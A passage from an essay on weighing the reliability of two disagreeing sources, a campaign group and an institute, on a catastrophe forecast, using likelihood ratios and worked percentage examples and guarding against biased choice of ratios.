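The letter and the two reports count as one piece of evidence because an error in the group's study would mislead everyone who relied on it. Counting them once is slightly too strict if the allied institutes did some of their own checking. The founder's sacrifice has a ratio above 1 only because it makes fraud less likely.

Counted separately, the markers make both sources look trustworthy, but the sources' estimates differ by a factor of at least 300, so they can hardly both be reliable on this question. If we rule that out, the most likely case is that neither source is reliable, at 38%, followed by only the campaign group at 32% and only the institute at 30%. These percentages come from relative weights of 1, 0.86 and 0.79. They are the chances that a source deserves trust, not the chances of a disaster.

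Suppose the campaign group also has a good scored record on questions about AI. Short-range accuracy is only weak evidence that a source can forecast catastrophe, so the outsider gives the record a ratio of only 2. The chance that the group is the reliable source rises from 32 to 49 percent. If the institute had the record instead, its chance would rise from 30 to 46 percent.

Levy's objection applies to the ratios too, because people may choose them to suit the side they already trust. An outsider who dislikes the campaign group could set the ratios for its endorsements and its advance conditions to 1, which would cut the group's figure from 46 percent to 26 percent. To guard against this, the outsider can write down a ratio for each kind of marker before finding out which side displays it, and use the same ratios for both sides.
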